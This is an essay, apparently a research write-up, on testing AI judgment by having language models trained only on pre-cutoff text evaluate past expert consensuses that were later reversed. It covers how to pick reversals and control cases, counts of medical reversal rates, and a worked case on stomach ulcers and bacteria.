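# Testing AI judgment on past reversals of expert consensus with date-limited models

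## What the test is and what it is meant to settle

Testing an AI system on past reversals of expert consensus is a proposed way to find out how much weight its disagreement with experts deserves. A reversal occurs when most relevant experts endorse a claim or practice and later give it up because of evidence. The researcher describes such a claim to a language model trained only on text from before the reversal, and asks whether the claim is sound. The model's record over a number of past cases is then evidence about its judgment on open questions.

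The test addresses a problem that arises when people must act on an AI system's advice but cannot assess it themselves. Suppose a system tells a health ministry that a standard treatment does not work, and the specialists reply that it does. The officials cannot settle this by reading the trials, which is why they employ specialists. Scientists outside their own niche are not much better placed. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) points out that even scientists cannot test everything a claim depends on, so they rely on reputation. An AI system has hardly any reputation on questions of this kind. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper on when it is rational to follow an AI system over human authorities, argues that the system's output should count as one reason among others and not simply replace human judgment. That seems sensible, but the officials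 still need to know how much weight to give the output.

In mathematics, a sceptic can check a claim without trusting its source. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites a post of July 2026 in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and a proposed counterexample can be checked by calculation. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the proof-checking program Lean can verify it even though human experts do not yet understand it. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean and relies on trials, which often take years, and the ministry has to decide before the trial ends.

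The proposed remedy is to test models on questions that have since been settled. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and later evidence pointed to a bacterium. The researcher gives the 1980 evidence to a model trained on nothing written after that year and asks how well it supports the acid explanation. An answer counts as a flag if, by a rule fixed in advance, it rates the consensus as likely to be wrong or poorly supported. One correct flag means little, because a model that objects to everything would raise it too. So the researcher adds control cases, which are consensuses from the same period and field that also faced challenge or doubt but have held up. A flag against one of those is a false alarm. With ten reversals and ten controls, a model that always objects would catch all ten reversals and raise ten false alarms. A model that caught six and raised one false alarm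 would give the ministry some reason to take its flags seriously.

### Why a present-day model cannot take it

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that this writing inevitably contains errors and half-truths. The model learns them along with the rest. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers so that it responds to questions.

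A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training text is supposed to end. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an article by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a mid-2025 cutoff. Without web access, the model could not name the winner of New York's November 2025 mayoral election. Later rounds of tuning can make a cutoff less exact by adding newer facts, though FutureSearch says it has never seen this in its own tests.

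A model from 2026 has the outcome of every famous reversal in its training text, probably many times. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of models that retrieve out-of-date documents, tested twelve models on questions about changed knowledge. All twelve scored at or near the maximum on settled reversals. Accuracy on recent reversals fell to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for a small Qwen model. This pattern suggests that the models relied more on memory than on judgment, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

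Telling the model to pretend that it is 1980 does not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using date-limited models to study the human mind. Even period style is hard to get through prompting. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that examples of period prose did not make a contemporary model write consistently in that style.

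Giving a modern model only old documents doesn't help either. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A modern model that defends the 1980 view may be following the document it was given, and one that argues against the view may be recalling the outcome, so neither answer shows how the model weighs evidence.

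The test therefore needs a vintage model, which is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training text that ends with 1930. Asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because “the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away”, but warned about smouldering animosities in Europe (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). Levine and colleagues concede that some details of the Second World War got past their filters, and that tuning with a modern model as judge shaped talkie's behaviour, so this is only roughly what an answer without hindsight looks like.

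### Backtesting, and why it fails with human experts

Finance has long used this kind of procedure, called backtesting. Backtesting a trading rule means working out how it would have performed if someone had followed it in the past. FutureSearch's example is the rule that a company is undervalued when its market value is below ten times last year's earnings, so a company that earned $100 million qualifies if it is worth less than $1 billion. The analyst uses historical figures to list every company that met the condition at each date, then calculates the return from holding those companies.

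A good result can still mislead. FutureSearch says that trading strategies that were profitable on past data rarely stay profitable, because the analyst overfitted them to the sample or misjudged the risk, or because other traders spotted the same pattern. Overfitting is also a danger in the consensus test, since a researcher who tries fifty wordings of the question and keeps the one that catches the most reversals has fitted the wording to those cases.

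Firms don't backtest human traders, because a trader can't forget the Brexit vote and say what they would have done just before it. They judge traders on their decisions as they come. Similarly, a gastroenterologist asked today whether the acid theory looked sound in 1980 can't forget what happened since. Gastroenterologists' writings from 1980 record only what they concluded then. No one can go back and ask them a new question, or show them a different selection of the evidence to see whether their answer changes. It is possible to test living experts on their judgments of today's consensus, but this is slow, since a consensus may take decades to fall.

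Language models cannot forget what they have learned either, but they have no information about events after their training cutoff. FutureSearch relies on the first few months after the cutoff. Testing on events a year old or more requires a previous generation of models, with a large loss of quality. The company also stores 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question at the time of the forecast, because a search engine restricted to old dates still leaks later information through updated articles and the choice of results. Few medical consensuses collapse within a few months of a model's cutoff, so testing on reversals that took decades requires building a model with a much earlier cutoff.

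### Evans's and Finnveden's case for going further back

Both FutureSearch and the makers of talkie credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the idea. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk given when 2024's models were current, Evans suggests training a model on text up to 2019 and backtesting it on the following five years. He is most interested in the first year of the pandemic, because human forecasters were often wrong that year. A model trained on text up to 1989 could instead be tested on whether it can reinvent ideas now known to be good, such as the web or quantum computing.

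Evans's argument depends on where examples of good reasoning come from. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, not to say true things, so a developer who wants truth needs "gold standard" examples to train on and test against. Evans names three sources. Human raters can score answers if they can tell good ones from bad. An algorithm can score them where known rules settle the matter, as in a board game. Historical data can also be used, because the later record contains the answer. When an AI system contradicts the experts, the best available raters are those same experts, who are a party to the dispute, and outside mathematics an algorithm rarely exists, so historical data is the remaining source.

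Evans says there is a "shadow of the future" on past data. What people keep depends on what they care about, so even a perfectly dated archive over-represents things that later turned out to matter. He thinks the amount of information leaking from the future can be low enough for the test to be worthwhile.

Lukas Finnveden made a related case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), an essay on how AI might improve the way a society forms its beliefs. Experimenters can control what an AI has seen more easily than what a person has seen, so they can run reproducible experiments on which ways of reasoning work. Forecasts more than a year ahead have no ground truth to train on. Finnveden would therefore like someone to train a competent model that has seen nothing from the last 3, 30, or possibly 300 years, and to use it as a "lab" for hypotheses about long-range forecasting.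 The longer spans would need a lot of synthetic text, which other models would have to write without including what they know about the present.

Finnveden's lab has a more modest aim than the ministry. The ministry wants to know whether to believe one particular system, which can't be tested directly because it already contains the outcomes. Researchers have to test a vintage model instead, usually a much weaker one, and then argue that the result carries over. The lab only compares methods of questioning models. If asking for the strongest objection first produced more correct flags and fewer false alarms across several vintage models, that would be a finding about the method, which researchers could then try on a current model. The lab's aim seems more achievable, though it still relies on the assumption, until someone checks it, that results from vintage models carry over to current ones.

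Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has called for measuring a closely related quality, a model's ability to challenge the knowledge in its own training data. He wants a B student who “sees and questions what everyone else missed” rather than an A+ student with an answer to everything.

### Noticing, forecasting and discovering

A model that rejects a consensus might show three abilities that are easy to confuse. Noticing means recognising that the evidence for a claim is too weak to justify the experts' confidence in it. Forecasting means predicting that the experts will abandon the claim. Discovering means finding what should replace it, which in the ulcer case was the bacterium. To pass the test, a model must notice or forecast, but it doesn't have to discover anything.

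Noticing that a consensus is badly supported and forecasting that it will be overturned lead to different answers more often than one might expect. A badly supported consensus can stand for decades because nobody funds the trial that would overturn it. It can also turn out to be true, in which case a model that flagged it was right about the evidence but is still scored as having raised a false alarm.

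*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) comes closest to measuring noticing. Tayebi Arasteh assembled about 45,000 clinical claims, including 395 once-standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned, and tested whether 22 models could judge the strength of the evidence behind a claim. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical estimator that read the models' internal activity did better, scoring 69.2 at flagging weakly supported claims, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. Most of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not transfer to other topics or grading schemes. The study also cannot show foresight, because it used ordinary present-day models. It does suggest that a model's stated opinion of the evidence may be a poor guide to what one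 could extract from its internal activity.

In the same data, Tayebi Arasteh gave nearly all of the 395 overturned practices a high grade for their apparent support before the reversal. The high grade was a default rather than a case-by-case judgment, so it may be too high for some of them. But to the extent that it is right, a model that looks only for thin evidence would accept many practices that were later overturned.

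*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests models on discoveries published after their cutoffs. It finds that a model that reasons well about current science may still be poor at predicting where science will go. Levine and colleagues took a cruder measurement with talkie. For each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, they calculated a surprisingness score, which measures how improbable the text was under the model, in bits per byte. The scores rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They show how far the world had moved from what the model could anticipate, but they don't show whether talkie could distinguish a failing consensus from a sound one.

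Demis Hassabis's well-known challenge tests discovery, by asking whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (“Can AI achieve an ‘Einstein-style’ scientific breakthrough?”), by the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026), summarises a report in *Nature* on attempts of this sort, most of which failed. Those failures are weak evidence about how well a model can judge a consensus, because a doctor in 1980 could have had good reasons to doubt the acid theory without knowing what should replace it.

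### What researchers have run so far

Most of what the test needs already exists. Tayebi Arasteh drew his 395 reversals from an existing catalogue of reversals in medicine. Several groups have trained vintage models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists TimeCapsuleLLM, with a cutoff of 1875 and 1.2 billion parameters; its own TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913 and 7.24 billion parameters; and talkie, which is larger and has a later cutoff. Every model on that list has a cutoff decades before the ulcer reversal or the dispute over dietary fat, so a researcher cannot simply test these models on those famous cases. FutureSearch has backtested forecasts over short horizons, with about 150 questions in its first set and 1,500 in its second.

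In the full test, a date-limited model would judge a set of consensus reversals mixed with control cases, under a flagging rule fixed beforehand, and the testers would count the false alarms. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a run, so the ministry in the example could not look up a score for any AI system.

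## Choosing the reversals and the control cases

A model's score depends heavily on which old disputes the test includes. A researcher who picks ten cases from memory will probably pick ten in which a lone dissenter turned out to be right, and a model that always sides with dissenters will then get full marks. Researchers should therefore write the selection rules before looking at any cases, starting with what counts as a consensus and what counts as its reversal.

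### What counts as a consensus

The best evidence of a past consensus is a document from the time in which experts took a clear position. Clinical guidelines are the most convenient, because a professional body issues them, dates them and usually grades each recommendation. In American cardiology, a class I recommendation means that doctors should give the treatment, while the weaker classes leave more to their judgment. But many fields have no guidelines, and medicine had few before the 1980s. Textbooks go back much further but run some years behind the research. Review articles are more current, but a single review may present only its author's side. Surveys of experts measure belief directly and would be the best source if they were more common.

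A workable rule is to count a claim as consensus only if two different types of document, both from the few years before the knowledge cutoff, state it without serious qualification. It also helps to check that no comparable body declined to endorse it. Two entries in the largest catalogue of medical reversals, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), show why this check matters. One is delivering a baby at once when the mother's waters break at 34 weeks or later but before term. The American and British colleges of obstetricians both supported this, so it was a consensus. The other is giving vitamin A to newborns in poor countries. An international group of vitamin A specialists supported this, but the World Health Organization said there was too little evidence for a recommendation. Because experts openly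 disagreed, this case can't test whether a model would dissent from a consensus.

The catalogue's threshold is lower than this. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines included it or they could show that people used it outside trials. When a peer reviewer asked whether this was too permissive, the team conceded that use might range from "some use to near total use". One entry concerns fitness trackers as an aid to weight loss, which were popular but had little expert consensus behind them. So the catalogue is a good place to look for cases, but someone has to check each one.

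### What counts as a reversal

*Medical Reversal* (Prasad and Cifu, 2011) gives the usual definition of a reversal in medicine. A reversal occurs when a new clinical trial contradicts current practice and is better than earlier trials in its controls, design, size or endpoints. One of the paper's examples is the routine use of stents, small tubes that hold narrowed arteries open, in patients with stable heart disease.

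Experts may keep defending a claim after studies contradict it, so a contradiction alone does not establish that the consensus reversed. Tatsioni (2007) examined articles that cited two well-known 1993 studies crediting vitamin E with protecting the heart, and found that some authors kept defending the benefit after large randomised trials had contradicted it. LITFL's *Medical Reversal*, a page on a teaching site for emergency and intensive care doctors, says a reversal typically takes about ten years to reach clinical practice.

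*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* uses a stricter criterion, which does require experts to change their minds. The latest edition of a guideline must recommend against something that the same society recommended in an earlier edition. This suits the test well because it provides two dated documents from the same body. The criterion also excludes cases where a new recommendation has taken the old one's place, which separates reversal from replacement. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* describes a replacement, in which the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase supplanted alteplase. Alteplase worked, so a model would have been wrong to flag it. *Reversals of Established Medical Practices* (Prasad, Cifu and Ioannidis, 2012) points out that doctors often have to abandon a practice simply because it never helped, and the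 test needs those cases.

Taken literally, though, the "no new recommendation" condition would exclude stomach ulcers, because antibiotics replaced long-term treatment to reduce acid. For a test of claims, it seems better to ask whether experts now think the old claim was false, even if a new recommendation replaced it.

Each reversal therefore has two dates, one when the overturning evidence appeared and one when the experts changed their position. The model's knowledge cutoff has to fall before the first date. If it falls between the two dates, the training data may include the refutation, and a correct flag would show only that the model rejected the consensus before the guideline committee did.

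The newer evidence can also be wrong. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, warns that a later study isn't necessarily correct just because it is larger or better controlled. The two studies may differ in their patients or in the other treatments those patients receive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review, a study that pools all the relevant trials, for each of their 396 reversals. The review confirmed the reversal in 209 cases and was inconclusive in 109. They found no review for the other 78.

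Some of the inconclusive cases are very doubtful. The catalogue includes nicotine patches in pregnancy because a trial of 1,050 women found no significant benefit. Of the women on patches, 9.4% stopped smoking, compared with 7.6% on placebo. A later review found that nicotine replacement raised quitting rates by about 40%, although the benefit seemed to disappear when the reviewers left out trials without a placebo. The catalogue also lists regular mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial it relies on, breast cancer deaths were 17% lower with screening, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force returned to recommending screening from the age of 40. I would not know how to score a model on either question, so it is sensible to leave such cases out.

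### Four kinds of reversal

A researcher cannot tell from a reversal alone whether anyone could reasonably have seen the problem. That depends on the decisive evidence, which at the cutoff may have been in print but misread, hard to find, or not yet in existence. The consensus may also have changed for reasons that had little to do with evidence.

Hormone therapy after the menopause is a good example of misread evidence. Doctors prescribed it partly to prevent heart disease. As Ioannidis recounts, a study that followed 48,470 women had found 44% fewer coronary events among those who took hormones, and a small randomised trial had found improvements in blood fats and a clotting protein. But women who choose to take hormones may be healthier to begin with, and better blood tests need not mean fewer heart attacks, so a good judge in 1996 could have said that this evidence did not justify the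 experts' confidence. The right flag was "poorly supported" rather than "harmful", because even a good judge could not have predicted that a trial of 16,608 women would find 29% more coronary events in the hormone group.

Evidence is buried when researchers did not publish it or the field forgot it. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats, until a large trial, CAST, found that the drugs increased deaths. British researchers had tested a related drug, lorcainide, in about a hundred patients in 1980 and found nine deaths on the drug against one on placebo, but they did not publish the result until 1993. A judge who had seen that result could have warned that the drugs might be dangerous. The result cannot be in the training data of a vintage model with a 1985 cutoff, so the researcher would have to add it to the case file and run the case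 both with and without it. People know to look for the lorcainide trial only because of what happened later, so for a fair comparison the researcher would have to search just as hard for unpublished trials in the control cases.

In other reversals, the decisive evidence came only with a new trial or instrument. Ioannidis describes a trial of 200 patients that suggested an antibody could almost halve deaths from a type of blood infection. A trial more than ten times as large then found slightly more deaths with the antibody, a difference within the range of chance. Before the larger trial, a careful reader could have said little more than that 200 patients were too few to be sure.

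Continental drift is the best-known example outside medicine. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and then moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic, but he could not convincingly explain what moved the continents, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. They changed their minds in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly because of the magnetism of old rocks and of the ocean floor, which nobody could have measured properly in Wegener's day. A good judge in 1930 could have said that the fossils needed a better explanation than vanished land bridges, and that the lack of a known force did not show that continents stay put. It would have been premature, though, to be confident that Wegener was right. This case could already be tested on talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff.

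Finally, values or definitions can change. Astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006 because they adopted a new definition, and nobody who called it a planet in 1990 had misjudged the evidence. Such cases are harder to spot in medicine. When a trial compared two established treatments, Herrera-Perez and colleagues required the more expensive one to do better, so a treatment could enter the catalogue partly because of its price. Circumstances can also change. Aspirin for people who have never had a heart attack became harder to justify as smoking declined and the risk of heart disease fell, while the risk of bleeding remained, so the original advice may well have been right when doctors gave it.

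Only cases in which the evidence was misread or buried directly test how well a model weighs evidence, because a better judgment was available at the cutoff and the researcher can say what it was. When the evidence came later, an answer that looks wrong may have been the best one possible at the cutoff, and a confident prediction of a reversal may have come true by luck. Those cases are still worth running because many of the ministry's open questions will be like them, but they measure forecasting and need a separate score. The test should leave out cases in which values, definitions or the world changed.

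### How often a consensus falls

Several groups have counted medical reversals, and their figures range from 4% to 54%. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) identified the articles in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice. *Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017), a master's thesis, did much the same for randomised trials in that journal over a longer period. Herrera-Perez and colleagues covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* applied a similar method to cancer research.

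Other researchers started with published findings and compared them with later sources. Ioannidis took clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each and looked for later studies that were larger or better controlled. In *Medical reversals in primary health care*, Ruchon (2019) took 408 trials that editors had selected as valid and useful for family doctors and compared their findings with a medical reference work in 2019.

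*Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) starts from the consensus, taking the strongest recommendations in 11 cardiology guidelines and checking what happened to them in the next edition. According to Internal Medicine World Report, the later committees retained 495 of the 619 recommendations, downgraded or reversed 57 and omitted 67.

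| Pool | What it counts | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Tests of established practices in one journal, 2001–2010 | 146 of 363 | 40% |
| Qureshi | Randomised trials of established practices in the same journal, 2000–2016 | about 330 of 611 | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | All trials of medical practices in three journals | 396 of 3,017 | 13% |
| The same catalogue | Only the trials of established practices | 396 of 1,644 | 24% |
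| *The frequency of medical reversals* | All randomised trials in leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 of 1,542 | 4% |
| Ioannidis | Highly cited claims that a treatment works, 1990–2003 | 7 of 45 | 16% |
| Ruchon | Findings of trials selected for family doctors | 34 of 408 | 8% |
| Neuman and colleagues | Strongest recommendations in cardiology guidelines | 57 of 619 | 9% |

These percentages have different denominators, so averaging them, or picking one as the rate at which experts turn out to be wrong, would be misleading. The catalogue of 396 reversals gives 13% if trials of new treatments count and 24% if they don't. Prasad and colleagues' 40% includes 79 inconclusive tests in the denominator. Excluding those tests would raise it to 51%, so they may explain much of the gap with Qureshi's figure.

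The 40% doesn't necessarily hold for everything doctors do, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They tend to run expensive trials where there is already some doubt, and editors at a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Untested practices could be more or less reliable than tested ones.

Ruchon's low figure uses a different unit, the finding of a trial, so a treatment that first looked useless and later turned out to work also counts as a reversal. Of the 35 reversals in the published version of the analysis, 17 were of this kind. About nine in ten findings were stable, but this includes trials on which no new evidence had appeared.

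The guideline figure is the most relevant for the ministry because it is based on what experts recommended, not on what someone later chose to test. It covers only one specialty and one revision, and it includes recommendations that the committee merely weakened, but it still gives a rough idea of how often a flag would be right. The model in the earlier example caught six of ten reversals and raised one false alarm in ten controls. If half of all consensuses were later reversed, about 86% of its flags would be right. If only one in ten were reversed, it would raise six correct flags and nine false alarms per 100 consensuses, so only 40% would be right. An equal mix of reversals and controls is fine for comparing models, but it can't show how many real consensuses are unsound.

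The pools also show which simple rules a model has to beat. Among Ioannidis's highly cited studies, later research contradicted or weakened five of the six that were not randomised, against nine of the 39 randomised trials. Those nine trials were also smaller than the rest. In the cardiology guidelines, NEJM Journal Watch reports, committees were most likely to downgrade or reverse recommendations that rested on expert opinion, and did so for only 3.8% of those supported by several trials. A model could therefore do fairly well by flagging whatever lacks a randomised trial. That would be little use in practice, because *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* found that 46% of recommendations from 2013 to 2024 rested on expert opinion. Ruchon's thesis suggested a few features that might predict reversal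 among his trials, including the level of evidence, but the published analysis found no significant association with any of them, so that pool offers no obvious simple rule.

Question sets built for testing language models, such as MedChangeQA and ChronoEvo, are further places to look for cases.

### Why each reversal needs a control

People retell the story of a reversal because the dissenter was right, and they rarely tell stories about doctors who wrongly attacked a sound treatment. A model that objects to everything would therefore score well on a list of famous cases. On the cardiology recommendations, the same model would raise 57 justified flags and 495 false alarms, leaving aside the 67 recommendations that the committees omitted.

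Obscure reversals from the catalogues are also better than famous ones because their histories are less likely to distort the case file or appear in the model's training text. Popular histories of famous cases make the decisive clue obvious and leave out the reasonable objections, so a researcher who learned about a case that way is likely to write the case file that way too. The more often later authors have retold a case, the more likely it is that some of the story has leaked into the training text.

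The controls must also include difficult cases. If every reversal had prominent critics and every control was as uncontroversial as the circulation of the blood, a model could score well just by detecting controversy. Prasad and colleagues' review provides better controls, with 138 established practices that someone doubted enough to test and that passed, all from the same journal and decade as the 146 reversals.

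Some control cases should include a serious dissenter who was wrong. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist at Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He could point to real puzzles, such as the long delay between infection and illness. The consensus held, and drugs that attack the virus later kept patients alive. Ioannidis lists the three-drug combination among the findings that later studies replicated. A model that sides with articulate dissenters would get ulcers right and AIDS wrong. But a model biased toward blaming microbes would get both right, so the set also needs a case in which researchers wrongly blamed a microbe. In 2009, for example, researchers reported a link between the virus XMRV and chronic fatigue syndrome, but the finding turned out to be the result of laboratory contamination.

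Cold fusion is a control from physics. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists thought this impossible, and their view has held up. Within months many laboratories had failed to reproduce the result, so the case file has to stop in the first weeks, while the question was still open. For a model like talkie, a suitable control would be the American physicist Dayton Miller's claim in the 1920s that his measurements contradicted Einstein's special relativity. Later physicists attributed his results to temperature changes in the apparatus.

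Choosing controls by hand lets hindsight bias the selection, because it is easy to pick dissenters who now look foolish. Ioannidis avoided this by using a mechanical rule to match highly cited studies with less cited ones. For each highly cited study, he read forward from 1 July in the same journal and year until he found a less cited one with the same basic design. The consensus test could use a similar rule and also require that someone had published a serious objection before the cutoff.

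### A selection procedure

Someone who does not run the test should choose the cases, ideally with a colleague, and without seeing any of the model's answers. They could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the fields, the cutoff dates, the number of cases and the date at which outcomes will count as settled. Publish these choices.
2. Take a complete list that someone else compiled, such as all the strongest recommendations in a set of guidelines or all the trials of established practices in a journal. Put it in random order.
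3. Work down the list and keep each claim that has two documents of the time showing a consensus. The person who does this should not look up the outcome.
4. Have two other people separately classify each claim as reversed, upheld or unresolved, with a third to settle disagreements. Herrera-Perez and colleagues used this arrangement. Drop the unresolved claims and report how many there were.
5. Sort the reversals by whether the decisive evidence was misread, buried or still to come. Remove those that came from a change in values, definitions or circumstances.
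6. Match each reversal with at least one upheld claim from the same field and period, with similar types of evidence and a published objection. Use the next one on the list that fits, not the most convincing one.
7. Put famous cases such as ulcers and continental drift in a separate set, with their own controls and their own score.
8. Lodge the full list with its outcomes somewhere the tester cannot change it. Give the tester the claims in random order without the outcomes, and allow no one to drop a case after the model has answered.

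The tester may still recognise some of the outcomes, especially the famous ones. But several hundred obscure claims are available, so most of the set can be cases the tester has never heard of.

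## Preparing a case: stomach ulcers and bacteria

Most people familiar with this subject know how the ulcer debate was resolved, so ulcers belong in the separate set of famous cases, and a good score on them would prove little. They are still a useful worked example because the original papers are easy to find and historians have checked parts of the usual account.

The case file needs a publication date for every piece of evidence, checked against the original document where possible. Later accounts are often slightly wrong, and a wrong date can put a paper on the wrong side of the cutoff. For example, Hektoen International's *The rise and fall of the peptic ulcer*, a short history from 2026, puts the arrival of two acid-blocking drugs, cimetidine and ranitidine, at around 1976, but ranitidine came about five years later. Official documents can contain errors too. In 1994, the US National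 Institutes of Health (NIH) held the conference that settled the ulcer question. The conference statement, NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), has February in its heading but January in its suggested citation. The reading list for the conference, NIH's *Current Bibliographies in Medicine*, confirms February.

### What doctors believed

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In 1910 Karl Schwarz summed up the usual view of its cause as "no acid, no ulcer", and this theory led to treatments that healed ulcers. From 1915 patients on the Sippy diet took milk and cream every hour with alkaline powders. In 1943 the surgeon Lester Dragstedt introduced vagotomy for ulcers, an operation to cut the nerve that stimulates the stomach to produce acid. Cimetidine then made it possible to suppress acid with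 a pill, and surgery became less common.

Few doctors thought that acid was the whole explanation, though. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) describe many proposed causes in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. A 1949 *Lancet* editorial reduced them to two possibilities, that the stomach's contents had become more corrosive or that its lining had become less resistant. Many doctors thought that personality and stress explained why only some people fell ill. In a 1937 passage reproduced in PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1*, Davies and Wilson described a typical ulcer patient with a long thin face and a look of apprehension. The surge of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War seemed to support the stress theory, although on the Eastern Front men in the front line had fewer ulcers than those further back.

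The case file should therefore contain two claims instead of one:

- Reducing acid heals most ulcers.
- People get ulcers, and get them again after healing, because of their constitution, their habits and emotional strain.

Only the second claim proved wrong. The 1994 conference still recommended acid-reducing drugs, alongside antibiotics, so the first claim held up and can serve as a control within the same case. A model that rejects both claims has raised a false alarm on the first. Neither claim mentions bacteria. Hardly anyone discussed them in connection with ulcers in 1950, so asking a model with that cutoff date whether infection might be involved would give it a large hint.

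For the 1950 cutoff, the *Lancet* editorial and Sullivan and McKell's *Personality in Peptic Ulcer*, a book published that year, nearly meet the rule of two types of document. The book attributes ulcers to the ratio of personality, emotional crises and heredity to the body's resistance, and does not mention bacteria. For the 1980s, Marshall and Warren, the two Australians who overturned the consensus, reported that doctors blamed relapses on an "ulcer diathesis", an underlying tendency to ulcers. Since they were attacking this view, the file needs a second document from someone who held it.

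### The early sightings of bacteria

Researchers had been seeing bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century but had difficulty showing that the bacteria had any effect. In the 1910s the American bacteriologist Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected tissue. Others could not reproduce his results, and by 1940 his theory had few defenders. A judge in 1950 would have known of a bacterial theory of ulcers mainly as a failed one.

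The best evidence for a different bacterium came from Freedberg and Barron (1940), in *The Presence of Spirochetes In Human Gastric Mucosa*. They examined stomach tissue that surgeons had removed from 35 patients, 19 with cancer and 16 with ulcers. In 13 of the 35 they found spirochetes, a name then used loosely for spiral bacteria. Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, cite this study as finding the bacteria in up to 37% of specimens. But the 1940 paper also reports that only two of 54 slides of tissue from patients with duodenal ulcers showed any. Freedberg and Barron saw no evidence that the bacteria had any role in disease, and thought the bacteria gathered where the tissue was already damaged. Someone who compiled the 1950 file from the 1984 paper would make the early evidence look stronger than it was.

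The 1940 paper contains details that a careful reader could have used. The patients had fasted and had their stomachs washed out before surgery, which could have removed most of the bacteria. The bacteria were hard to see without a silver stain. Freedberg and Barron left tissue from two stomachs standing for up to 21 hours to see whether the bacteria were simply multiplying in dead tissue. They concluded that standing made little difference, although in one stomach they found bacteria only after seven hours or more.

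In the printed discussion after the paper, Frank Gorham, a doctor from St. Louis, said that for about ten years he had given bismuth injections for stubborn ulcers “with encouraging results”. He suspected an infection and called for a further search. Bismuth is now known to kill the ulcer bacterium. In later retellings, several doctors describe ulcers that vanished while they were treating patients for syphilis, but in the printed record only Gorham reports anything similar, and his claim is much weaker.

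### Palmer's study and what it changed

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a three-page paper, *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human*, that seemed to settle whether spiral bacteria live in the human stomach. He found none, and concluded that earlier researchers had seen bacteria from the mouth that had multiplied after death or close to ulcers. Radomski and colleagues put his sample at 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, while Marshall, in a 1983 letter to the *Lancet*, gave it as 1,140 biopsy specimens.

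Palmer cited Freedberg and Barron but used the standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin, instead of silver. The choice of stain can matter a lot. In their 1984 paper, Marshall and Warren examined 96 patients with both a silver stain and the Gram stain, another common method, and found bacteria in 56. The silver stain showed bacteria in 55 of those patients and the Gram stain in only 33. The stain may not fully explain Palmer's result, though, because pathologists have since seen the bacteria faintly with the stain he used, and a large share of his subjects must have been infected. A judge who had read Palmer's paper and Freedberg and Barron's in 1955 could have said that Palmer's negative result was weaker than its sample size suggested, but would have needed a new study to say that it was wrong.

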